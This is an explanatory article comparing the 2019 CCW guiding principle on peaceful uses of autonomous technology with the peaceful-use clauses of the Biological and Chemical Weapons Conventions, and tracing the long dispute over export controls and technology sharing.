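# Peaceful-use clauses in arms control: the 2019 principle on autonomous weapons, the biological and chemical weapons treaties, and AI

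## The 2019 principle on peaceful uses of autonomous technology

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human carrying out those steps. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held three informal meetings before creating a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, in 2016. The group has met since 2017.

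Much of what goes into an autonomous weapon is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The cameras, navigation software and image-recognition models in an attack drone can closely resemble those in a delivery drone. Governments regulate trade in dual-use items through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

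When a treaty restricts the military use of a dual-use technology, states with a civilian industry may fear that the restriction will also limit that industry, while states without one may fear that foreign suppliers will cite the treaty to refuse sales. Negotiators address these fears with peaceful-use clauses, which protect or promote civilian use of the technology. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention are such clauses, and both also commit states to help one another. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted a more limited version for autonomous weapons.

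### The wording

The principle is the tenth of eleven guiding principles, lettered (j). Under it, neither discussions nor "any potential policy measures taken within the context of the CCW" should "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a paper by the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, repeats the principle word for word.

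Principle (j) uses "should", the weaker of the two verbs in the list, like the principles on risk assessment and on security against hacking. Under other principles, human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", accountability "must be ensured", and states "must" determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The opening lines also make the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A state that thought a CCW measure had damaged its civilian AI industry could therefore complain that others had departed from agreed guidance, but not that they had broken the law.

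Principle (j) is about talks and measures and assigns no duty to any state, so nobody has to sell, teach, fund or share anything. In the terms common to peaceful-use clauses, it is a no-hampering rule, which says the treaty should not obstruct civilian development. It does not include a cooperation duty, which would require states to help one another get equipment, materials and knowledge.

The principle's mention of "discussions" is odd. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a paragraph-by-paragraph reading by a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, called the idea that talks alone could affect technological progress "wildly out of step with reality". If hampering means prohibiting, that is plainly right. A more charitable reading is that years of talk about killer robots could give a whole field a bad name and put off funders or students. The United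 States had something like this in mind when it later wrote that technology should not be stigmatised, but it gave no example of CCW talks slowing any research.

The phrase "within the context of the CCW" narrows the principle considerably. The principle does not cover UN General Assembly resolutions or a treaty on AI negotiated elsewhere. In resolution 80/57, on LAWS, the General Assembly recognised that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare", but this statement does not limit what governments may do about the technology. It is less clear whether the principle covers national export controls. An ordinary licensing decision is not a CCW measure. But if a future protocol restricted transfers of autonomous weapons and a government relied on it to refuse to export a navigation chip, the buyer could argue that the refusal was a measure taken in the context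 of the CCW. The government could answer that it was applying its own law. The wording does not settle who would be right.

The phrase "progress in or access to" covers two interests that often belong to different states. Progress matters most to states that develop the technology, while access matters most to states that have to buy it or learn it from others. A measure can harm one interest without affecting the other. For example, a rule that kept advanced autonomy software inside a few countries would limit access for other states but might not slow development in those few.

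Principle (j) protects peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies", a term the list of principles does not define. Elsewhere the list usually refers to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and Article 36 asked whether the first term is part of the second, contains it, or covers the same ground. If the terms mean the same thing, the principle protects civilian uses of whatever technologies the expert group is discussing. If "intelligent autonomous technologies" is the broader term, it covers most of AI, and a state could invoke the principle against a measure only remotely related to civilian products.

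Principle (j) is also in tension with principle (f), under which states developing or acquiring new autonomous weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups. Principle (f) is about weapons and (j) is about peaceful uses, but they conflict when the same software serves both. Principle (f) is then a reason to be careful about who gets the software, while (j) is a reason to allow access to it. The list gives neither principle priority.

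### Where the principle came from

Principle (j) dates from 2018, although it is usually dated to 2019. The expert group worked out a list of "possible guiding principles" in 2018, and the US Congressional Research Service (2020) dates the states' agreement on guiding principles to that year. Article 36 compared the two versions and found that the 2019 text added only paragraph (c), on the interaction between humans and machines, so the peaceful-use sentence was already in the 2018 list. The CCW's annual meeting adopted the eleven principles in November 2019 as an annex to its final report. France and Germany also promoted them, with the content unchanged, as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping.

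It is less clear who wanted the sentence. Article 36 wrote that "some delegations", which it did not name, had raised the worry about socially useful technology, and was unsure whether they were sincere or were just adding another obstacle. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* defends principle (j) in detail. It dates from September 2020, after the principle was adopted, so it is good evidence of how the United States reads the principle but weak evidence of who proposed it.

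The United States first cited the civilian benefits of autonomous technologies: driverless cars, artificial assistants, better medical diagnosis and surgery, and fewer road accidents. It then argued that the same technologies might save lives in war by helping armed forces comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. It concluded that governments should not restrict research and development on the grounds that the results could be used in weapons, and that the use of such technologies "for defensive or other beneficial purposes should remain unhindered".

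The second conclusion goes well beyond the text. Principle (j) protects peaceful uses, and a missile-defence system that picks its own targets is defensive but not peaceful in any ordinary sense. Under the American reading, a principle meant to keep weapons rules from restricting civilian technology would also be an argument against rules on some weapons. Other states had not agreed to that in 2019 and would have had good reason to object, because most military programmes can be called defensive.

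The American commentary also leaves out other countries' access to the technology, covering only research, development and use. An omission from a single paragraph may mean little, but the United States is a leading exporter of this technology and has extensive export controls. Access is also the half of principle (j) that an importing state would care about most.

### Does the principle answer a real danger?

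The group Article 36 largely rejected the concern that a rule on autonomous weapons would restrict civilian technology. States can draft a weapons rule so that it leaves other technology alone, and the group found it "implausible" that they would accidentally ban sensors, computers and algorithms. It added that representatives of the technology sector were not raising this concern. As a precedent, it cited the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Surgeons, surveyors and manufacturers continued to use lasers after the ban.

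The precedent is sound but limited, because blinding lasers were easier to define than autonomous weapons. A weapon built to blind people is a distinct object with few civilian counterparts, and the protocol identifies it by its design. Autonomy depends largely on software and on how components work together. The characterisation of LAWS that the expert group settled on in 2026 is based on what a system can do, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, warns that a literal reading could include parts of a sensor network merely because they might feed a targeting cycle. Fitting the characterisation does not make a system banned, so Article 36's main point still holds, but the drafting needs more care than it did with lasers.

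Article 36 conceded that the fear that a legal instrument might constrain access to certain technologies was possibly "a more reasonable concern". Once officials regard a capability as dual-use, it argued, decisions about where that capability may go become open to politics, even if no treaty prohibits anything. Article 36 again thought that everything would depend on the drafting, and allowed that this part of principle (j) might give useful guidance when states came to write actual measures.

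This concession probably matters more than the criticism around it. Drafters can exempt civilian goods from a prohibition in one line, but it is much harder for them to stop a licensing officer in another country from being suspicious.

Article 36 wanted states to ask what social benefits they expected from new technologies, particularly weapons technologies, and to work against social inequalities, rather than promise not to hamper peaceful uses. That would have moved the CCW towards some positive commitment. This was never likely, because the CCW exists to restrict weapons and has no programme of technical assistance in AI to offer.

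In *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty spoke for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The statement listed the protection of peaceful uses, Principle 8 in the list under discussion, among the "uncontroversial points" that states there had already agreed on. Docherty complained that the list restated existing law and points already settled while most states in the room were asking for a binding instrument, and that principles which mention "potential policy measures" are not themselves measures.

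Article 36 and Human Rights Watch can both be right. Nobody in Geneva was proposing to restrict driverless cars, so states gave up nothing by agreeing not to. But agreement was easy partly because no rule on trade was yet in prospect. A state can accept that access to peaceful technology should not suffer and still refuse a particular shipment because it doubts the buyer's purposes. The wording of principle (j) offers little support to either side in such a dispute.

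### What later drafts kept

In their 2022 proposal, Australia, Canada and four other states reaffirmed all eleven guiding principles in the preamble but did not develop principle (j), on peaceful uses, any further. In the operative part, which sets out what states must or should do, they expanded several other principles into full paragraphs, each labelled with its source: (b) on responsibility, (c) on human-machine interaction, (e) on legal reviews, (f) on security and (g) on risk assessment. They also included several reminders there to bear in mind national security and "restrictions on commercial proprietary information" when states share their practices, which protects those who hold technology but does not help those who seek it.

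By the end of 2025 the main negotiating draft no longer contained the peaceful-use sentence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a set of formulations on which the expert group had reached provisional consensus, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. It contains a characterisation of LAWS, prohibitions and requirements under IHL, measures to ensure human judgement and control, and provisions on testing, bias and accountability. Several of the 2019 principles remain in recognisable form, including the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The text also retains the caveat on proprietary information, attached to the exchange of practices on legal reviews.

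One explanation is that the draft hardly needed such a clause, because its rules apply only to LAWS. Article 36 had recommended this technique of sparing civilian technology through a narrow rule, which makes a separate promise unnecessary. Only one paragraph came close to affecting industry and trade. Under it, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, storing or passing on any LAWS that nobody could use lawfully under IHL. They could keep or transfer such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, and would have to destroy them afterwards. Even this paragraph covered only finished weapons, not components. But a government that must not transfer certain autonomous weapons needs some way of recognising them at the border, and it would probably have used its export-control system, so this is where principle (j) was most likely to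 matter.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed the paragraph. He explained why in the session of 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made and unofficial transcript. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He therefore left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia said it would have liked the text to deal with transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities, and with the danger of such systems being diverted to someone else.

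The chair did not cite civilian technology as a reason for the deletion, so the deletion cannot be credited to principle (j). It did, however, remove the provision most likely to test that principle.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as an agreement among all 128 states parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey, which has a large drone industry, explained how it understood the text. According to another unofficial machine transcript from the United Nations, it said that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It added that the report should not affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activity,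 or be read as requiring them to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Turkey asked for its statement to be recorded and posted on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but it shows them how Turkey will interpret the text. Like principle (j), it seeks to protect research from the side effects of a weapons rule, but it differs in two ways. First, it covers research and industry that are "legitimate" but not necessarily peaceful, which includes arms manufacturers. Second, it explicitly rejects any duty to share, whereas principle (j) mentions access. Together with the American commentary of 2020 and the repeated caveats about proprietary information, this suggests that the focus of protection has been shifting from the users of civilian technology towards its owners. However, the evidence is a handful of documents,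 mostly from states with strong arms industries, and importing states may well still interpret the 2019 principle differently.

The September report probably has no substantial element on peaceful uses, though it could refer to principle (j) in passing. A week after the report was adopted, In den Bosch presented its contents to the committee preparing the CCW's five-yearly review conference. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, which is also machine-made and unofficial, he lists the characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL with its prohibitions, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability, but does not mention peaceful uses. An oral summary could easily omit a line that refers back to the 2019 list. In any case, nobody has repealed principle (j), and under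 its mandate the group was to build on its earlier conclusions, which include the 2019 principles.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority of members backed talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of drafting. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone an hour and a half later, and the states settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold supports a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American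 and Russian opposition.

Løvold's account does not mention principle (j). The disputes it describes are over whether to negotiate at all and whether the result would be binding. The conference's final document may still refer to the guiding principles. The new round of work is a discussion within the context of the CCW, so principle (j) applies to it. For now, the principle adds little to the protection members already have, since a government that fears for its civilian industry can withhold its consent. It would matter more once an instrument existed, because each state would then apply the rules through its own licensing office and the buyer would have no veto.

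## How the biological and chemical weapons clauses work

Other countries' licensing offices already apply the rules on biological and chemical weapons to buyers. Both treaties include a peaceful-use clause much longer than principle (j). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no body to verify compliance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997.

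Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC both contain a no-hampering rule, a right to take part in exchange, and a duty to cooperate. Article XI adds rules on trade restrictions and a review of national trade regulations. Principle (j) also uses the verb "hamper" but has only the no-hampering rule. Its drafters may have taken the verb from the older treaties, but the word is common in diplomatic English, so the shared wording is weak evidence of that.

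### The nuclear forerunner

The model for Article X was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons while its other members gave up the option of having them. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All parties also have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and a duty to facilitate it. Parties that are able to must help develop peaceful applications, taking into account the needs of developing areas.

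The no-hampering rule comes from a different part of the NPT. Article III requires international inspections of nuclear material, but they must "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". The concern was that inspectors would get in the way of the civilian nuclear industry.

Similar language appeared in a 1970 Polish text for a combined ban on biological and chemical weapons. It entered the separate biological negotiations in 1971, two years after they began, in a draft from the Soviet Union's allies that largely mirrored the NPT. Non-aligned states then proposed several amendments, including one that obliged parties to cooperate in the "development and application" of biological discoveries. The amendments met little resistance. The final text omits the NPT's inalienable right and its reference to developing areas.

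CBW Events' *A return to cooperation and assistance under Article X* (2024) calls the article "a key bargain" in which states renounce biological weapons and accept controls that must not hinder peaceful biology. That describes the later politics better than the drafting. Revill and Garzón Maceda (2022) write in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, that the negotiators gave the article limited attention. The negotiators also had less to bargain over than in the nuclear case, because the BWC bans the weapons for everyone.

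### Article X of the BWC

Paragraph 1 begins with the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biological agents and toxins. As in the NPT, each party has a right to take part in the exchange and an obligation to facilitate it. The right is limited because the paragraph does not identify a supplier or entitle a party to any particular machine. The exchange must be the "fullest possible", but the article does not say whether security concerns can limit what is possible.

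The paragraph's other sentence imposes the stronger duty to cooperate. Parties "in a position to do so shall also co-operate" in developing and applying biological discoveries to prevent disease or for other peaceful purposes. "Shall" makes this an obligation, but each government decides for itself whether it is in a position to help, and the article doesn't specify how much help to give or to whom. *Managing Technology Transfers under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Zmorzynska and Jeremias, 2012) traces the long argument over Article X to this lack of detail.

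They also point out that private companies own many of the relevant items, such as vaccines. A government can license an export or pay for a training course, but it often has no technology to hand over. The United Kingdom told other members in 1995 that states could not dictate what information biotechnology companies released.

Paragraph 2, the no-hampering rule, requires states to implement the BWC "in a manner designed to avoid hampering" members' economic or technological development, or international cooperation in peaceful biology. The NPT applied this phrase to inspections. The BWC has no inspections, so the phrase applies to everything states do to carry out the treaty. That includes complying with Article III, which forbids them to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them. A government that refuses an export to comply with Article III is implementing the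 BWC, so paragraph 2 applies to the refusal. But the paragraph protects peaceful exchange only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", and Article III is one of those provisions.

### Article XI of the CWC

The CWC's preamble expresses a desire "to promote free trade in chemicals", an aim with no equivalent in the BWC's Article X. Paragraph 1 of *Article XI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, closely follows the BWC's no-hampering rule. One difference is that states must implement the CWC "in a manner which avoids hampering" development, while the BWC calls for a manner "designed to avoid" hampering it. Read literally, the CWC requires states to succeed in avoiding it, not just to try.

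The other difference is that the CWC protects activities "for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", which include more than peaceful purposes. The treaty defines them to include law enforcement and also military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, so the clause protects trade in rocket fuel as well as fertiliser. The United States later read principle (j) as protecting some military uses too, but the CWC's members had agreed on a list of permitted purposes.

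Paragraph 2 begins "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", so nothing in it overrides the ban. It gives states a right to research, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use chemicals, which Article X of the BWC does not spell out for biology. It then repeats the BWC's right to participate in exchanges and duty to facilitate them, but not its requirement that states in a position to do so cooperate in development. On paper, the CWC's cooperation duty is therefore lighter, although the CWC has an organisation, the OPCW, that can run programmes and the BWC does not. The OPCW describes promoting peaceful exchange while upholding the ban as "a very delicate balancing-act" that requires it and its members to support capacity-building together.

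The rest of paragraph 2 bars members from maintaining restrictions among themselves, "including those in any international agreements", that would impede trade or the spread of knowledge in peaceful chemistry and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the CWC. This could apply to the Australia Group, an informal group of states, first convened in 1985, that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological dual-use items. But the prohibition is partly circular. Article I of the CWC forbids states to help anyone make chemical weapons, so an exporting state can argue that its controls carry out that obligation and are therefore compatible with the treaty.

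States also may not use the CWC as grounds for measures that it does not provide for or permit, or use another international agreement to pursue an aim that conflicts with it. A government can partly avoid this rule by citing its own law when it refuses an export. Finally, each state undertakes to review its existing regulations on the chemical trade and make them consistent with the CWC's "object and purpose". The article does not set a deadline or assign anyone to check the result. The object and purpose also include both preventing chemical weapons and promoting trade, so a state could finish its review without relaxing any controls.

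| | BWC, Article X | CWC, Article XI | CCW, principle (j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty provision | Binding treaty provision | Political guidance |
| Who is bound | All parties; the duty to help develop biology falls on those "in a position to do so" | All parties | Nobody; the guidance is for the CCW's 128 members |
| No-hampering rule | Yes: implementation "designed to avoid hampering" | Yes: implementation "which avoids hampering" | Yes: talks and measures "should not hamper" |
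| Right to take part in exchange | Yes | Yes, plus a right to make, transfer and use chemicals | No |
| Cooperation duty | Yes: facilitate exchange and cooperate in development | Yes: facilitate exchange | No |
| Rules on trade restrictions and review of trade regulations | No | Yes | No |
| Body that follows it up | Review conferences and a small support unit | OPCW | None of its own; members can raise it at CCW meetings |

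### Where each text draws the line around a weapon

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The CWC counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The same substance can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on its purpose and quantity. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Doctors use tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but a government with a large stockpile and no medical programme to match would have trouble justifying it.

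A purpose test covers substances discovered after the treaty was written, and it spares civilian industry without a separate exemption. But a substance's purpose can change, and outsiders have to infer it from evidence such as quantities, customers and factory records. Both treaties define prohibited equipment by its design. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, is not a biological weapon under the BWC because it is not designed to use agents for hostile purposes. Supplying one to a known weapons programme would still be unlawful assistance under Article III.

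The LAWS talks took a different approach. According to the United Nations transcript for the evening of 4 September 2026, the chair said "What matters is what a system is capable of doing" and put on record that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered wording based on design or primary function and had not adopted it. Ireland had opposed "designed to" on 31 August, according to another United Nations transcript, because it would create a loophole. For instance, a manufacturer could have argued that it designed a weapon to work under an operator's supervision, even if the weapon could also find and attack targets alone.

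A capability test need not cover civilian technology. A delivery drone can recognise objects and choose between them, but the wording that the expert group adopted, quoted by EJIL: Talk!, characterises a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". A delivery drone contains no weapon, so it is outside this characterisation however sophisticated its software is. If someone attaches a bomb and reprograms the drone to find victims, the armed drone falls within it.

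The boundary is less clear for components. Earlier drafts required weapons and components to be "functionally integrated", while the new phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari's EJIL: Talk! post illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system under the old language. The chair said the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. On a broad reading, a commercial mapping service might become a component while an autonomous weapon was using it, though the same service would fall outside the characterisation when it guided a tractor.

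A peaceful-use clause also has a different function under each approach. Under the BWC and the CWC, a state that proves its purpose is peaceful has largely proved that its chemical or agent is not a weapon. The LAWS characterisation does not depend on whether a use is peaceful, even though principle (j) protects "peaceful uses". It covers an armed system even if the owner has good intentions, but not an army's unarmed surveillance drone.

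### Three refused licences

Suppose a developing country belongs to the BWC, the CWC and the CCW, and its companies order three products from another member state: a 500-litre fermenter for a vaccine plant, thiodiglycol for dyeing textiles, and navigation modules for drones that survey crops. The exporting state's licensing office refuses all three orders, citing a risk of diversion to weapons.

In the fermenter example, the buyer's government can invoke both paragraphs of Article X. It can say that the exporter has failed to facilitate the exchange of equipment for peaceful purposes and is implementing the BWC in a way that hampers vaccine production. The exporter will reply that Article III requires it to be careful and that "fullest possible" does not mean every sale. If the exporter had refused the sale because of general economic sanctions, the no-hampering rule would be harder to invoke,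 since sanctions imposed for other reasons are not obviously a way of implementing the BWC. The obligation to facilitate exchange would still apply.

The buyer can take this complaint to the exporter under Article V of the BWC, which commits members to consult one another about problems in applying the treaty. Revill and Garzón Maceda suggest this route for disputes over export refusals, though they doubt it would satisfy every state. The buyer can also speak at a review conference. Article VI allows members to complain to the UN Security Council about a breach of the BWC, but the five permanent members have vetoes there. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about alleged weapons work in Ukraine rather than trade. None of these bodies is responsible for examining the licence application and deciding whether the refusal was justified.

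The buyer has a stronger case over the thiodiglycol. Thiodiglycol is both a mustard gas precursor and a solvent for dyes and inks, and the CWC allows members to trade it with one another for permitted purposes. The buyer can invoke the no-hampering rule, the obligation to facilitate exchange and the ban on incompatible trade restrictions, and can ask whether the exporter has reviewed its regulations. The buyer may also have better evidence, because a plant that uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it, and the OPCW can inspect plants that use more than ten tonnes. A clean inspection record does not guarantee that nobody will divert the next shipment, but the vaccine plant has no such record to offer because the BWC has no inspectors.

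If talks with the exporter fail, the buyer can take the dispute to the OPCW's Executive Council or to the annual conference of all members without the exporter's consent. The Council can offer to mediate. The International Court of Justice can give a binding judgment only if both governments agree to go there, so the exporter can prevent one by refusing. The Council or the conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission.

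For the navigation modules, the buyer can point only to principle (j), which does not oblige the exporter to supply anything. The buyer can show that a module with no weapon attached is not a LAWS, but the exporter's concern is that someone will later build it into one. The refusal is also likely to rest on national controls that have little to do with the CCW. Zmorzynska and Jeremias distinguish the Australia Group from the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which states coordinate controls on missile technology, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Navigation equipment for drones falls under the latter two.

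The CCW has no organisation like the OPCW to receive a complaint about the modules. The buyer's government can raise the refused shipment at CCW meetings, but it would probably achieve more by asking members to include a clause on access in the instrument they have agreed to draft.

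## The dispute over export controls and technology sharing

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries began to require licences for such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. According to the Australia Group's *History*, Australia then proposed that these countries align their controls, and 15 of them and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

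The Australia Group is still not based on a treaty. Its members agree by consensus on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each member applies the lists through its own licensing law. They added biological items in the early 1990s. As of June 2026, the group had 42 member countries plus the European Union (Australia Group, 2026). Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). China, Russia, Iran and Pakistan are not members, and a new member needs the consent of every existing member.

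In 1993 the Australia Group agreed on a clearer procedure under which all members would respect any member's refusal to export. Without such a rule, a buyer turned down in one country could go to the next. The rule also means that one government's doubts can cut a buyer off from dozens of suppliers.

### What each side argues

Most developing states negotiate in disarmament meetings through the Non-Aligned Movement. Many of them base their case on what the treaties require of members. A country that joins the CWC gives up chemical weapons and opens its industry to inspectors, and Article XI provides that the treaty will not hamper its development. Its companies then need approval from governments that follow joint rules it had no part in writing. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the Australia Group's lists included chemicals that the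 CWC does not list, and that its members' controls in principle made no distinction between countries inside and outside the treaty. Developing states replied that CWC members did not need a second system of trade controls because the treaty already had its own.

Secrecy makes this worse because the group publishes its lists and guidelines, but its members share their export refusals in confidence. A buyer that does not know why it was refused cannot correct a mistake or fix a weakness in its own security. Iran has a further grievance because attacks on it led to the group's creation, and it is now among the countries whose suspected weapons activities the group discusses.

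Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also argue that economic sanctions violate Article X of the BWC by cutting off medical supplies. In 2016 Venezuela, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, proposed a procedure to settle disputes over refusals to supply medicines, vaccines, diagnostics and related equipment, possibly with a standing body to run it.

The exporting states answer that the treaties themselves require licensing. The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* cites Article I of the CWC and Article III of the BWC, which ban assisting weapons programmes. A government cannot comply with either ban if it doesn't know what its companies are selling. In another statement, the Australia Group called neglect of this responsibility "tacit support" for making weapons of mass destruction.

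They can add that membership of a treaty does not prove good faith. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction. In May 2026, after the government that made the declaration had fallen, the head of the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. An exporter that had treated Syria's membership as sufficient assurance would have been wrong, even though the CWC has inspectors.

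Exporters also gained a stronger legal argument in 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to maintain effective export controls, partly to keep these weapons from terrorists. Many states have since set up licensing systems, and Brockmann reports that most use some version of the Australia Group's lists. It is therefore hard to argue that export controls as such violate the treaties. The objections to how the group works are more persuasive, because a duty to prevent assistance to weapons programmes justifies checking a sale but not denying the buyer any way to contest the result.

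### Refusals, and sales that nobody attempts

Exporting governments often say that they refuse very few licences, but the available figures do not measure this well. In its reports on Article X, the United States gives the share of its biotechnology and life-science exports that need a licence, but not how often officials refuse one. In the collection edited by Revill and Garzón Maceda, Amanda Moodie of the US National Defense University suggested that states report their refusals as well.

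Even a complete count of refusals could understate how often export controls hinder legitimate sales. Richard Lennane, a former head of the BWC's support unit, argued in the same collection that refusals are rare partly because companies seldom apply unless they are sure of approval. He described three ways a legitimate sale can fail without any government blocking it. A supplier may decide a small order isn't worth the paperwork, even if approval is certain. It may not apply if approval is at all uncertain. Or a freight company may decline to carry controlled material, especially to a destination where it makes little money.

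A provincial hospital that orders diagnostic reagents could run into all three. The exporting country's government could truthfully report that no official had refused the order, even though the hospital still had no reagents. Lennane concluded that hampering was taking place even though no government intended it. He did not measure how much, but he proposed, among other things, a body to collect that data.

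If he is right, both sides have been arguing about the wrong problem. A tribunal for refused licences would not help a buyer whose supplier never applied for one. Simpler licences for small medical orders, or an arrangement with freight companies, might help more, and either would leave exporting states in control of their decisions.

### The 1992 bargain

Export controls were among the last issues that the CWC's negotiators settled. The chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, described the two positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* in June 1992. Some states wanted all separate export-control arrangements to end once the treaty was in force. Others wanted to make sure the treaty did not endanger their sovereign right to control their own trade.

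His compromise was to begin inspections of the chemical industry gradually and let states revisit their export controls as the inspections built confidence. In the meantime, he strengthened the draft in the importers' favour. Under an earlier version, states had to avoid hampering development only "as far as possible", and he deleted those words. He also extended the ban on trade restrictions to cover restrictions in international agreements, if those restrictions were inconsistent with the treaty's object and purpose.

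Von Wagner took this to mean that other restrictions aimed specifically at chemical weapons would lose their legitimacy to the extent that the treaty succeeded in excluding the use of those weapons, but that states could keep controls that served unrelated purposes.

The final treaty instead measures restrictions against "the obligations undertaken" in it. This change probably made it easier for exporters to defend their controls as a way to carry out Article I.

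In August 1992 the Australia Group's members also promised the conference that they would review their controls as states carried out the treaty, with the aim of removing them for treaty members in full compliance. That November, according to Hansard (1992), a British minister told Parliament that the group had undertaken to review its work for consistency with the treaty, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls.

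The group kept its controls and expanded. It had 30 member countries in 1996, the year before the CWC came into force, and has since added 12 and extended its rules to cover terrorists. Its members can reply that they promised relief only to countries in full compliance, and that the discoveries in Syria show why they were cautious. But each exporting government decides for itself whether a buyer complies, so an importing state could not make exporters keep the promise. Developing states have good reason to say that exporters did not meet the expectations of 1992. It is harder to show that exporters broke the treaty, because the chairman's explanation and the group's statement are not part of its text.

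### The failed protocol to the BWC

The BWC's members tried to add a verification system to the treaty through the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a draft protocol from 1995 to 2001. The group's mandate also covered cooperation under Article X. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review how members carried out the article. Members disagreed over the committee's powers, in particular whether it could prescribe new measures or judge whether a country had complied.

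The dispute over refused exports was more bitter. Several non-aligned states wanted an international body to settle such cases, but several Western states would not give up their authority over export licences. In November 2000 China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan proposed consultation and clarification as a first step. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text the following spring. Under it, an executive council could review a member's concerns about Article X and possibly make recommendations to the states involved, but could not overturn a refusal.

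This divided the developing states. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation that followed the talks, Brazil, Chile and South Africa joined the European Union in welcoming the text as a basis for further work, although it did not meet all their concerns. China, Iran and Pakistan were wary and treated it only as reference material. About forty countries had expressed support by the end of the session. On 4 May 2001, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for negotiations to resume on the older draft, which still contained many disputed passages.

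The United States ended the process that July by rejecting the protocol. It argued that inspections would not reliably detect cheating and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The Acronym Institute reported that Cuba complained the Americans had insisted on weakening several clauses and then cited the text's weaknesses as a reason to reject it. Some non-aligned delegations called for the Ad Hoc Group to reconvene and finish the protocol, but it never did.

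### Cooperation through the OPCW

Chemical cooperation has an institution to run it, the OPCW, which funds research projects in developing countries, places young scientists in advanced laboratories abroad and supports scientific conferences. It also has a programme for women in chemistry and another for Africa. In 2011 the CWC's members adopted a framework for carrying out Article XI.

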